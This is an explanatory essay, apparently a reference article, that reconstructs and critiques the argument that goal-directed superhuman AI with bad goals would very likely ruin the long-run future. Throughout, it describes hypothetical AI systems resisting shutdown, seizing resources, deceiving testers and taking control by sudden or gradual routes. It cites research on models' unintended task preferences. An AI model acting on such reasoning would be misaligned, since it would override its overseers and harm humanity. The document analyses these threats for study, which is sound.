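# The argument that goal-directed AI systems with goals opposed to human wellbeing would very likely make the long-run future bad

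## What does the argument say?

One of the most common arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity is roughly as follows. People will probably build AI systems that are more capable than any human. Those systems will probably pursue goals, and their goals will probably conflict with human wellbeing. Very capable systems tend to achieve their goals, so their goals, rather than ours, will shape the long-run future, and it will very likely be bad. According to the argument, AI systems could cause this harm by pursuing their goals effectively, even if nobody misuses them and nothing malfunctions.

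"Inconsistent goals", a shorthand for the problem, means goals inconsistent with human wellbeing, not goals that contradict one another, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples. Such contradictory preferences do matter to one part of the argument, about whether AI systems will pursue goals at all. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, describes a future that AI systems steer in ways "at odds with long-run human welfare or the realization of human values". Because of the "or", this includes a future in which people live comfortably but little else that they cared about survives.

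### The three steps

Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, wrote out the argument in order to look for holes in it. The outline in Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), draws on years of conversation among people who worry about AI. It has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
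2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

We can call these the goal-directedness premise, the bad-goals premise and the control premise. We can illustrate them with a slightly expanded version of Grace's example, in which an online retailer puts a superhuman AI system in charge of raising its revenue.

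AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page by Grace, Young and Josh Hart, defines a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. The definition is deliberately broad and includes humans, although their preferences are often inconsistent.

One reason to expect goal-directed systems is that businesses would pay for them. Software without goals could do much of a retailer's thinking, but a person would still have to work out what would serve the retailer's objective and ask the software for each piece. A goal-directed system would do that planning too. Goal pursuit might also arise without developers intending it. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, and a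 tendency to pursue goals may help it score well.

Grace's remaining reason is a family of "coherence arguments". A person with circular preferences among fruit would pay a penny each time to swap a pear for an apple, the apple for an orange, and the orange for a pear, ending up with the same pear and three pennies poorer. A system that can notice such losses in itself has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and so may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

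At the far end of that tidying stands an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. An expected utility maximiser weights those numbers by probability and always takes the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

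Suppose the retailer's system values outcomes by revenue. An advertising campaign would certainly bring in $10 million. Trying to drive a rival out of business has an even chance of bringing in $30 million or nothing, for an expected value of $15 million, so the system chooses that. The effect on the rival's staff or the town where they live does not affect the choice unless somebody included it in the utility function.

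Few real systems are maximisers of this kind, and Grace thinks the difference matters. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they never try to rebuild the world for Walmart's sake, because their makers didn't design them to. Such systems are goal-directed in the weak sense, but the second step of the argument depends on something closer to the maximiser.

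Suppose the retailer gets a strongly goal-directed system that tries to increase revenue. Grace argues that the outcome could be comparable to an empty universe, partly because goals that are both useful and acceptable seem hard to find. Nobody knows how to make a machine pursue what humans want, and a goal close to that may be little better than one far from it. Most goals give a system some reason to control everything it can. Human value may also be "fragile", meaning that an agent with values merely similar to ours would build a future with almost nothing we care about.

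Bad goals that are profitable for a while, on the other hand, seem easy to find. For example, a system whose only aim was to maximise the retailer's revenue might serve the company very well at first. It would continue to do so until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm society, with no regard for ethics except where breaking the law was still too expensive.

Choosing a better goal would not be enough either. Grace points out that no one knows how to give a powerful AI system a specific goal, and that training may well leave it with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. For example, the retailer's system might end up with the goal of raising the figure in the sales ledger, which it could do without selling anything.

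So the company may choose the objective badly, or training may fail to deliver the objective it chose. Either way, the result is misaligned in the sense used in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which reserves the word for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives rather than its skill. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was trying to do the right thing and failed. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. However, his definition depends on what designers intend, and designers can intend harm. A ruthless retailer might get the system it wanted, even though that system harms everyone else. The bad-goals premise covers that case too, because it is about whether a system's goals are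 opposed to human wellbeing. Other writers use "misaligned" more broadly for any system with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. They need to state the degree of misalignment, because the broader term covers both slightly misaligned systems and murderous ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual reply to the objection that such an intelligent system would see how pointless it is to wreck a society for a shop's takings. The thesis, set out in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it wants because it helps to reach another. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and a system could have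 any amount of that while wanting only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

His companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. The retail system, whose final goal is revenue, cannot increase revenue if somebody switches it off, and it can increase revenue further with more money and computers. So if the thesis is right, the system will have some reason to resist being switched off and to acquire money and computers.

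The argument needs its third step because a system with bad goals does little harm if it lacks the means to reach them. Grace gives two routes to control, either of which would be enough. On the sudden route, a superhuman system quickly destroys humanity, either because it can already design very powerful technology and carry out very clever strategies, or because it gains these abilities by repeatedly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion". The retail system would have a motive to destroy humanity, since people would object to its plans and might stop them.

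On the gradual route, power and resources flow, year after year, to whoever is better at getting them. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) describes AI systems outdoing people as workers, investors, political strategists and persuaders, until humans hold influence only where the AI systems choose to grant it. Our retail system would out-negotiate and outbid everyone until its revenue target shaped more of the economy than any human wish did.

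Disempowerment is the loss by humans of the ability to shape their own future. Carlsmith stresses that this doesn't require a single machine to rule the world, just as chimpanzees are disempowered relative to us although no single human rules them. It doesn't require humans to die either. An existential catastrophe, in the sense Carlsmith borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction is the obvious case. Whether permanent disempowerment always qualifies is a separate question, which Carlsmith addresses in its own premise.

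### What changed in 2024

The 2024 wiki page keeps the three steps but first states two assumptions that the earlier outline had left mostly implicit. One is that humanity will eventually develop superhuman AI, which the page defines as AI that can match any human at nearly every task and far outperform all humans at some. This definition is stricter than Grace's in 2022, which required only that a system be somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

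The other assumption is that nobody makes any further special effort to reduce the risk. Grace and her co-authors assume this because they want the argument to help people decide whether to make such efforts, which requires knowing what would happen without them. They do not think such efforts are unlikely. The conclusion is about what happens "by default", so a future in which people saw the danger and worked hard to avoid it, and succeeded, would not refute it.

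Two changes of wording matter more than they look:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems have goals? | "any given system" is likely to | "at least some" systems are likely to |
| How bad are the outcomes they prefer? | "about as bad as an empty universe" | "as bad as human extinction" |

The weaker first premise, that at least some superhuman systems will be goal-directed, is far easier to defend. Unlike the original premise, it would hold even if only a handful of systems had goals and all other software had none. But the third step still starts from the supposition that *most* superhuman systems have bad goals, so anyone who adopts the weaker premise has to explain how a handful of systems could matter so much.

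The new measure of badness is also different in kind. An empty universe contains nothing of value to anyone, while human extinction leaves open what comes afterwards. Someone who thinks AI systems could lead worthwhile lives might therefore consider human extinction much less bad than an empty universe.

The later version also drops the fragility of value as a supporting reason and relies mainly on the claim that most goals give a system reasons to seek knowledge, power and global reach. According to this version, people can define goals that keep a system's behaviour tightly constrained, but such systems would probably not be valuable enough for anyone to build. It adds that even if developers could give AI systems good goals at will, different developers would choose different goals, and competition would favour whichever systems did best. Safer systems might not be the cheaper or more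 profitable ones.

AI Impacts has varied in how strongly it states the conclusion. In June 2024, its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gave only "some chance" of a future opposed to long-run human welfare. Its fuller page says an extinction-level bad future is likely by default if the premises hold, but adds that nobody knows how likely the premises are. It rates the argument as a whole "suggestive but not watertight".

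### Where the argument came from

The idea of machines that improve themselves is older than the argument. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to 1965, when I. J. Good suggested that an intelligent enough machine could raise its own intelligence and would then become far more intelligent than humans. Good's "intelligence explosion" explains how machines could become so capable, but not what they would do with that capability.

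Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so he argued that it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, unless its makers design it very carefully. He applied this reasoning to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but he thought careful design could produce systems with human values, and he ended the talk by expressing that hope.

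Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but was much more cautious with it. In 2012 he concluded that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence would share the values we associate with wisdom, or would limit itself so as to leave human interests alone. He was warning against complacency rather than making a forecast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he added a third element, that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. From the three together he concluded, in the passage that AI Impacts quotes, that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". This is stronger than his 2012 conclusion, but it still stops short of saying that extinction will happen.

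Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long made the argument in its strongest form. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he presented the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as numbered statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) granted that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge.

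Carlsmith's 2021 report was partly an answer to that sort of difficulty. He broke the argument into six premises and avoided talk of utility functions where he could. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and raised that to above 10% a year later. Grace concluded in 2022 that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but she could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. In their review *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to take arguments of this type as meant to show that their conclusions are plausible, not that they are proven or very probable.

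Yudkowsky's estimate is higher. When he first met the reporter who wrote the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the argument to a mass audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they insist that they are not exaggerating.

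Yudkowsky and Soares reason much as Omohundro and Bostrom do. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. They attribute the threat to indifference to humans, not malice. Their conclusion is also conditional. They call the situation "not hopeless" because nobody has built such a system yet and people can still decide not to. They differ from Grace mostly in how confident they are in each step.

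## Does the conclusion follow, and how probable is it?

Even if every premise of the argument is true, the conclusion might not follow, because the premises might not connect with one another. The premises might also each be likely and still leave the conclusion unlikely. Both problems arise here, and we can examine them before asking whether any premise is true.

### From some systems to most

The 2024 rewording left a gap in the argument. The first two premises now suggest only that *some* superhuman systems will have bad goals, while the control premise is still about what happens if *most* of them do.

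Suppose the world contains 1,000 superhuman systems. Of these, 950 answer questions and have no goals, 50 pursue goals, and 40 of the 50 pursue bad ones. The first two premises hold in this world, but the control premise doesn't apply, because it requires most of the systems to have bad goals and only 4% do. AI Impacts drops the word "most" without explanation when it draws its conclusion, writing only that "some such systems will have goals" and will probably achieve them.

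Grace's 2022 outline largely avoids the problem, because its control premise is about most *goal-directed* systems, not most superhuman systems of every kind. A smaller difficulty remains, because "each system probably has bad goals" is not the same as "most systems have bad goals". If each system has a 70% chance of bad goals and the systems are independent, most systems in a large population will almost certainly have bad goals. But if developers train all the systems the same way, so that they all turn out well or all turn out badly, the chance that most have bad goals is only 70%.

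To close the gap in the 2024 version, we need to add the premise that the goal-directed systems would have enough power to decide the outcome even if they were a minority. One reason to believe this is that, on the sudden route to control, a single system could be enough. Another is that, on the gradual route, systems that try to gain resources may end up with more of them than systems that don't, so 5% of the systems could hold most of the power. A shorter version of the argument from AI Impacts refers to the "aggregate goals" of some advanced systems and adds that those systems will probably be able to get their way against human wishes, so it doesn't depend on what share of all AI systems they make up.

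However, the extra premise is a substantial claim. In the imagined example above, people have 950 superhuman systems to help them against the other 50. AI Impacts makes this point in its own list of counterarguments, where it compares advanced AI systems with humans who have the best available technology, including AI without goals.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a different fault in 2021. They reconstructed the argument with just two premises:

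1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal.

The claim that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk is much weaker than the claim that a bad future is very likely. Müller and Cannon objected that even the weaker claim doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, a set of abilities at least as good as a human's in every area that matters. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. They tried to repair the argument by using a single meaning throughout, and tentatively concluded that no such repair works.

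Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. People who accept the argument readily suppose that the AI would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why it would not also realise that killing all humans is bad. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics, so this limit on what the AI can realise seems arbitrary.

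Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider any of these thoughts, but that they need not change what it does. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing its goal is nearly always a mistake.

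Häggström allows that a machine might sometimes change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal, but for the sake of paperclips. He concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and that both premises can use "intelligence" in that sense.

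This reply works partly by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not discover that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". His answer is consistent, but it leaves open whether real AI systems will have fixed final goals. Häggström also considers moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's goals, and accepts that it leaves some questions unsettled.

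Bales and colleagues offer a simpler answer to Müller and Cannon. Many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first undergoing a moral transformation. If general intelligence and dangerous goals occur together so often in humans, it is hard to see why they couldn't in AI.

The three-step version defines superhuman AI by how well a system performs tasks, so it doesn't depend on the word "intelligence" in this way. Müller and Cannon's worry still applies, but as an objection to the bad-goals premise, because a system that is better than us at ethical reasoning might also come to want better things. We can't settle whether it would by analysing the form of the argument.

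### Likely steps and an unlikely conclusion

Suppose someone thinks the goal-directedness premise has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, they give the bad-goals premise 60%, and if both are true, they give the control premise 70%. The probability that all three hold is:

P(all three) = P(goals) × P(bad goals, given goals) × P(control, given both) = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

They think each step is more likely than not, but they give the whole chain only about a one in three chance of holding. For three equally probable steps to give a 90% chance of the conclusion, each would need a probability of about 97%. AI Impacts seems to recognise this, since it gives each premise a "substantial" probability but the conclusion only a "non-negligible" one, which is much weaker than "very likely".

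One reply is that the steps are correlated. For example, if training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, it probably also gives developers little control over what those goals are. This matters if 80%, 60% and 70% are the probabilities of the steps considered separately. The chance that all three are true could then be as low as 10%, if they tend not to be true together, or as high as 60%, the probability of the least likely step, if they do. Correlation could therefore nearly double the 34% that comes from multiplying the three probabilities.

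Each probability in the calculation above is conditional on the earlier steps being true, so it already accounts for the correlation. But Carlsmith warns that people may not really imagine the earlier steps being true when they choose the later numbers. He also warns that people may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so that adding steps lowers the total. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 73% for an argument with three steps and 35% for one with ten. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky, who calls this sort of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

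The other reply is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, because a similarly bad future could come about in other ways. If the whole chain has a 34% chance of holding, and a similarly bad future has a 10% chance if the chain fails, the total probability is 0.34 + (0.66 × 0.10), or about 41%. If those other ways are likely enough, the total can exceed the probability of the least likely step in the chain.

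Neither reply makes it wrong to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few premises can hide this. Someone who thinks the product is too low needs to say which step deserves a higher probability, or which other route they have in mind.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in an argument of this kind, assuming the earlier premises were true, and multiplied the estimates together. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could do with power over humans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

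| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
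| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The two 40% figures reduce the total most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but that it might not be so hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, particularly if developers train strongly against visible power-seeking. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless systems deceived their testers.

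His other 40% reflects the difference between a disaster and a complete loss of control. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might respond to a disaster of that size before things got worse. But he also thought humanity's prospects would look dire if matters had gone that far.

Carlsmith acknowledges that these numbers are unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity. To check whether the number of premises was lowering his answer, he tried a version with three and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He didn't think this was a strong test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

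In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, but his note gives only the new total, so we can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

Carlsmith's estimate also depends on its 2070 deadline, and he invited readers to substitute their own forecasts of AI progress. If we treat it as certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and keep his other figures from 2021, the total rises from 5% to 8%. So faster AI progress alone doesn't make catastrophe likely on his figures. To reach 90% with six equally probable premises, each would need to be above 98%.

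Carlsmith restated the argument in a 2025 chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes this six-premise argument, but he states each premise without the condition that the earlier ones are true. This makes the premises easier to discuss one at a time, but the probability of the conclusion is no longer simply the product of their probabilities. Thorstad objects to the premises about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking, because he doubts that AI systems would want power if getting it meant disempowering humanity.

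### A version with five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked where he could find the argument for "AGI ruin" set out with premises and a conclusion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It is about AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. Its premises are roughly:

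1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value it for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will soon make them capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the premises above, early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
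5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The conclusion follows from these premises, but largely because the fourth premise connects the others to it. A critic who thinks the probabilities don't add up to "very likely" can therefore reject that premise. The fifth premise also changes the subject of the argument. AI Impacts considers only what would happen by default, whereas Bensinger predicts that the efforts people make will probably fail. His conclusion is therefore a forecast that successful safety work would refute.

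Bensinger says that people come to believe in AGI ruin by updating on many separate lines of evidence, not through a deduction like this one. That is a reasonable way to form a belief. A detective may be sure who committed a crime without relying on any single chain of reasoning. But it makes the belief harder for outsiders to check, since each believer may have relied on different evidence.

### Survival stories

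We can also start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe four main ways this could happen, and a difficulty for each:

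- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. Recent progress, and the talent and money going into AI, suggest otherwise.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country or company could gain by carrying on.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. But resources are scarce, and humans will try to control these systems, so there are reasons to expect conflict.
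- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The more powerful the systems, the more reliable this has to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these four layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger gets through every slice. To find the probability of that, they multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each had a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 41%. For the risk to be below 1%, with all four equally likely to work, each would need nearly a 70% chance of working even after the previous ones had failed. This illustrates why they think dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence.

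The arithmetic is much the same as Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues note that denying each premise of a similar argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung produces a survival story. Framing the argument in terms of survival stories mainly makes optimists explain what they expect to happen, as well as criticise what pessimists expect.

However, their result isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They consider a few thousand years, and a ban on AI research or a technical barrier is much less likely to last that long than until 2070. They also use "destroy" loosely, to include a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

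In a commentary on the paper, Dung identifies a weakness in each method. An argument like Carlsmith's covers only some of the ways things could go badly, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it covers only some of the ways things could go well. Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, we would know that at least one estimate was wrong. The bounds allow for scenarios that were left out, but they hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right.

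His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which no system can take over because the others would stop it. He argues that adding a fifth category called "everything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add Dung's story to the list. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, your friend probably won't stay away for some entirely different reason. The comparison seems generous to their method, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of a civilisation living with superhuman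 AI.

### What do experts think?

AI Impacts surveyed roughly 2,800 AI researchers in 2023. According to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a web page that collects such estimates, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment within about a century. The mean was much higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

These figures show that many researchers took the risk seriously in 2023, but they are three years old. They are also weak evidence about this particular argument, because a researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking of misaligned systems or of people using AI as a weapon. Two researchers could also give the same answer while disagreeing about every premise.

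In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give for their views on AI. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

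On existential risk, the study found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Koçak and colleagues used the models to compare every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one from a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For these pairs, they used the models to look for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences. They then compared each premise type's share of the root disagreements with how often that type appeared in the arguments.

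| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers disagreed less about values and present facts than you would expect from their arguments. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

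The study is a limited guide to expert opinion. Fridman chose the guests, so the number of pessimists and optimists doesn't tell us how common either view is among experts. The study also pairs every conclusion with every opposing one, so a talkative guest counts many times. And people often don't state their values, so the models had to infer many of them. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project had experts on opposing sides talk to each other for months, and also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Those experts barely moved towards agreement.

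The most common pessimistic story in the podcast was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. It appeared in 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers. Ten optimistic speakers answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI will lack the drives that would lead it to harm us, because it is designed by people rather than produced by evolution.

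## Will advanced AI systems be goal-directed?

AI Impacts defines goal-directedness broadly enough to include a chess program, so weakly goal-directed AI already exists. It is harder to predict how strongly superhuman systems will pursue goals. The premise that AI systems with bad goals would very likely make the long-run future bad depends on systems that search for any effective way to achieve their goals, whereas a chess program considers only moves in the game.

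Grace places goal-directed systems on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A slightly better thermostat has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees. It upgrades your house, pays for research, influences your culture and builds a mining empire. A perfect utility maximiser would be at the far end, but no physical system can be one, because the necessary calculations are intractable. Grace calls everything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser a "pseudo-agent", a category that includes humans.

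She is most interested in weakly goal-directed systems. For example, a robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy your house. But it doesn't search for ways to make houses tidy, so it wouldn't invent a new method in a strange house, and it has no reason to make itself more consistent. It would be useful in much the same way as a maximiser, without the feature that makes maximisers dangerous. So for each of the three reasons to expect goal-directed AI, we need to ask how strongly goal-directed it would lead systems to be.

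### Economic value

Businesses want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective. Grace accepts this but thinks businesses also have commercial reasons to limit goal-directedness. If a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong objective does great damage, a less powerful one will probably do minor damage, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. She therefore expects demand to settle on systems that do much of what their users want without too many harmful side effects. These systems would still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the side effects would harm people other than the users.

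The researcher Eric Drexler goes further and argues, as Bales and colleagues report, that people can and should build advanced AI systems that lack goals in the relevant sense.

By late 2026, AI companies sell agents as well as tools that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. An agent is usually a language model that works in a loop. It receives an objective, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, sees the result and chooses again. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. In 2022, Grace imagined an economy in which people mostly wanted tools, like the text generator GPT and the image generator DALL-E, but that picture has held up poorly.

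So companies are willing to build systems that plan, and customers are willing to use them. This strongly supports the weaker form of the premise, that at least some superhuman systems will have goals, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they will be maximisers. An agent that repairs a piece of software and then stops has pursued a goal without trying to control everything that might affect the software. Grace's other picture, of systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, fits today's agents better.

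### Goals that nobody intended

Goals might also arise in training if pursuing them helps a system score well. But as Bales and colleagues point out, using a score to train a system is different from the system having goals. A system could learn to score well without having the goal of a high score, or any goal at all.

Grace did not know what sort of system modern training most naturally produces, but in 2022 she guessed it was something closer to the robot with many rules. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to share her doubts. A language model moves from one internal state to the next as it writes or acts, and almost none of the possible patterns of movement amount to optimising a fixed objective. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers unless developers put considerable effort into making them do so.

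Even if very few of a neural network's possible settings make it an optimiser, training could still find one of them. Almost none of the possible settings produce grammatical English either, but training finds some that do. Hägele and colleagues claim only that we shouldn't expect optimising to be easier to train than other properties. Developers now put a great deal of effort into training agents to finish long tasks, so whether advanced AI systems will be goal-directed depends largely on how well that effort works.

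In a small test, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models did better overall, but as models got larger, their systematic error shrank faster than their inconsistency. This suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming at it over many steps.

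There is better evidence that training can produce stable preferences nobody asked for. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models choices between tasks and had them start the one they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a short or a long version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 5 words or 10. Models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, like alphabetizing, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The comparison held the length of the output fixed, so the difference wasn't simply a preference for less writing.

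This is surprising, since companies want their models to do tedious work and train them to be helpful. Wang and colleagues could not test the models before their final stages of training, so they can't say where the preference comes from. An aversion to alphabetising is also very different from a plan for the future of the world. But it counts against the idea that AI systems will have only the preferences their developers intended.

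### Coherence arguments

The coherence argument implies a stronger form of goal-directedness than the other arguments do, because it is an argument for maximisers in particular. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens by asking why an AI would care that academics like the formula for expected utility. The proposed answer is that any other way of choosing wastes resources.

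Suppose an agent would pay a cent to swap a pear for an apple, an apple for an orange, or an orange for a pear. It starts with a pear and one dollar, and a trader offers it one swap at a time.

| Swap | The agent gives up | It now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | a pear | $1.00 |
| 1 | the pear and 1 cent | an apple | $0.99 |
| 2 | the apple and 1 cent | an orange | $0.98 |
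| 3 | the orange and 1 cent | a pear | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds the agent has its pear and one cent. One more swap leaves it with an apple and no money. It preferred each of the 100 swaps to keeping what it had. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

The example shows that someone who knows about circular preferences can exploit them, but not that anyone will. An agent that never meets such a trader loses nothing, and an agent that foresees the exploitation might refuse the first swap. More importantly, circular preferences are only one way to fall short of maximising expected utility.

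Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out what the full argument would need. A mathematical theorem says that an agent will act as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
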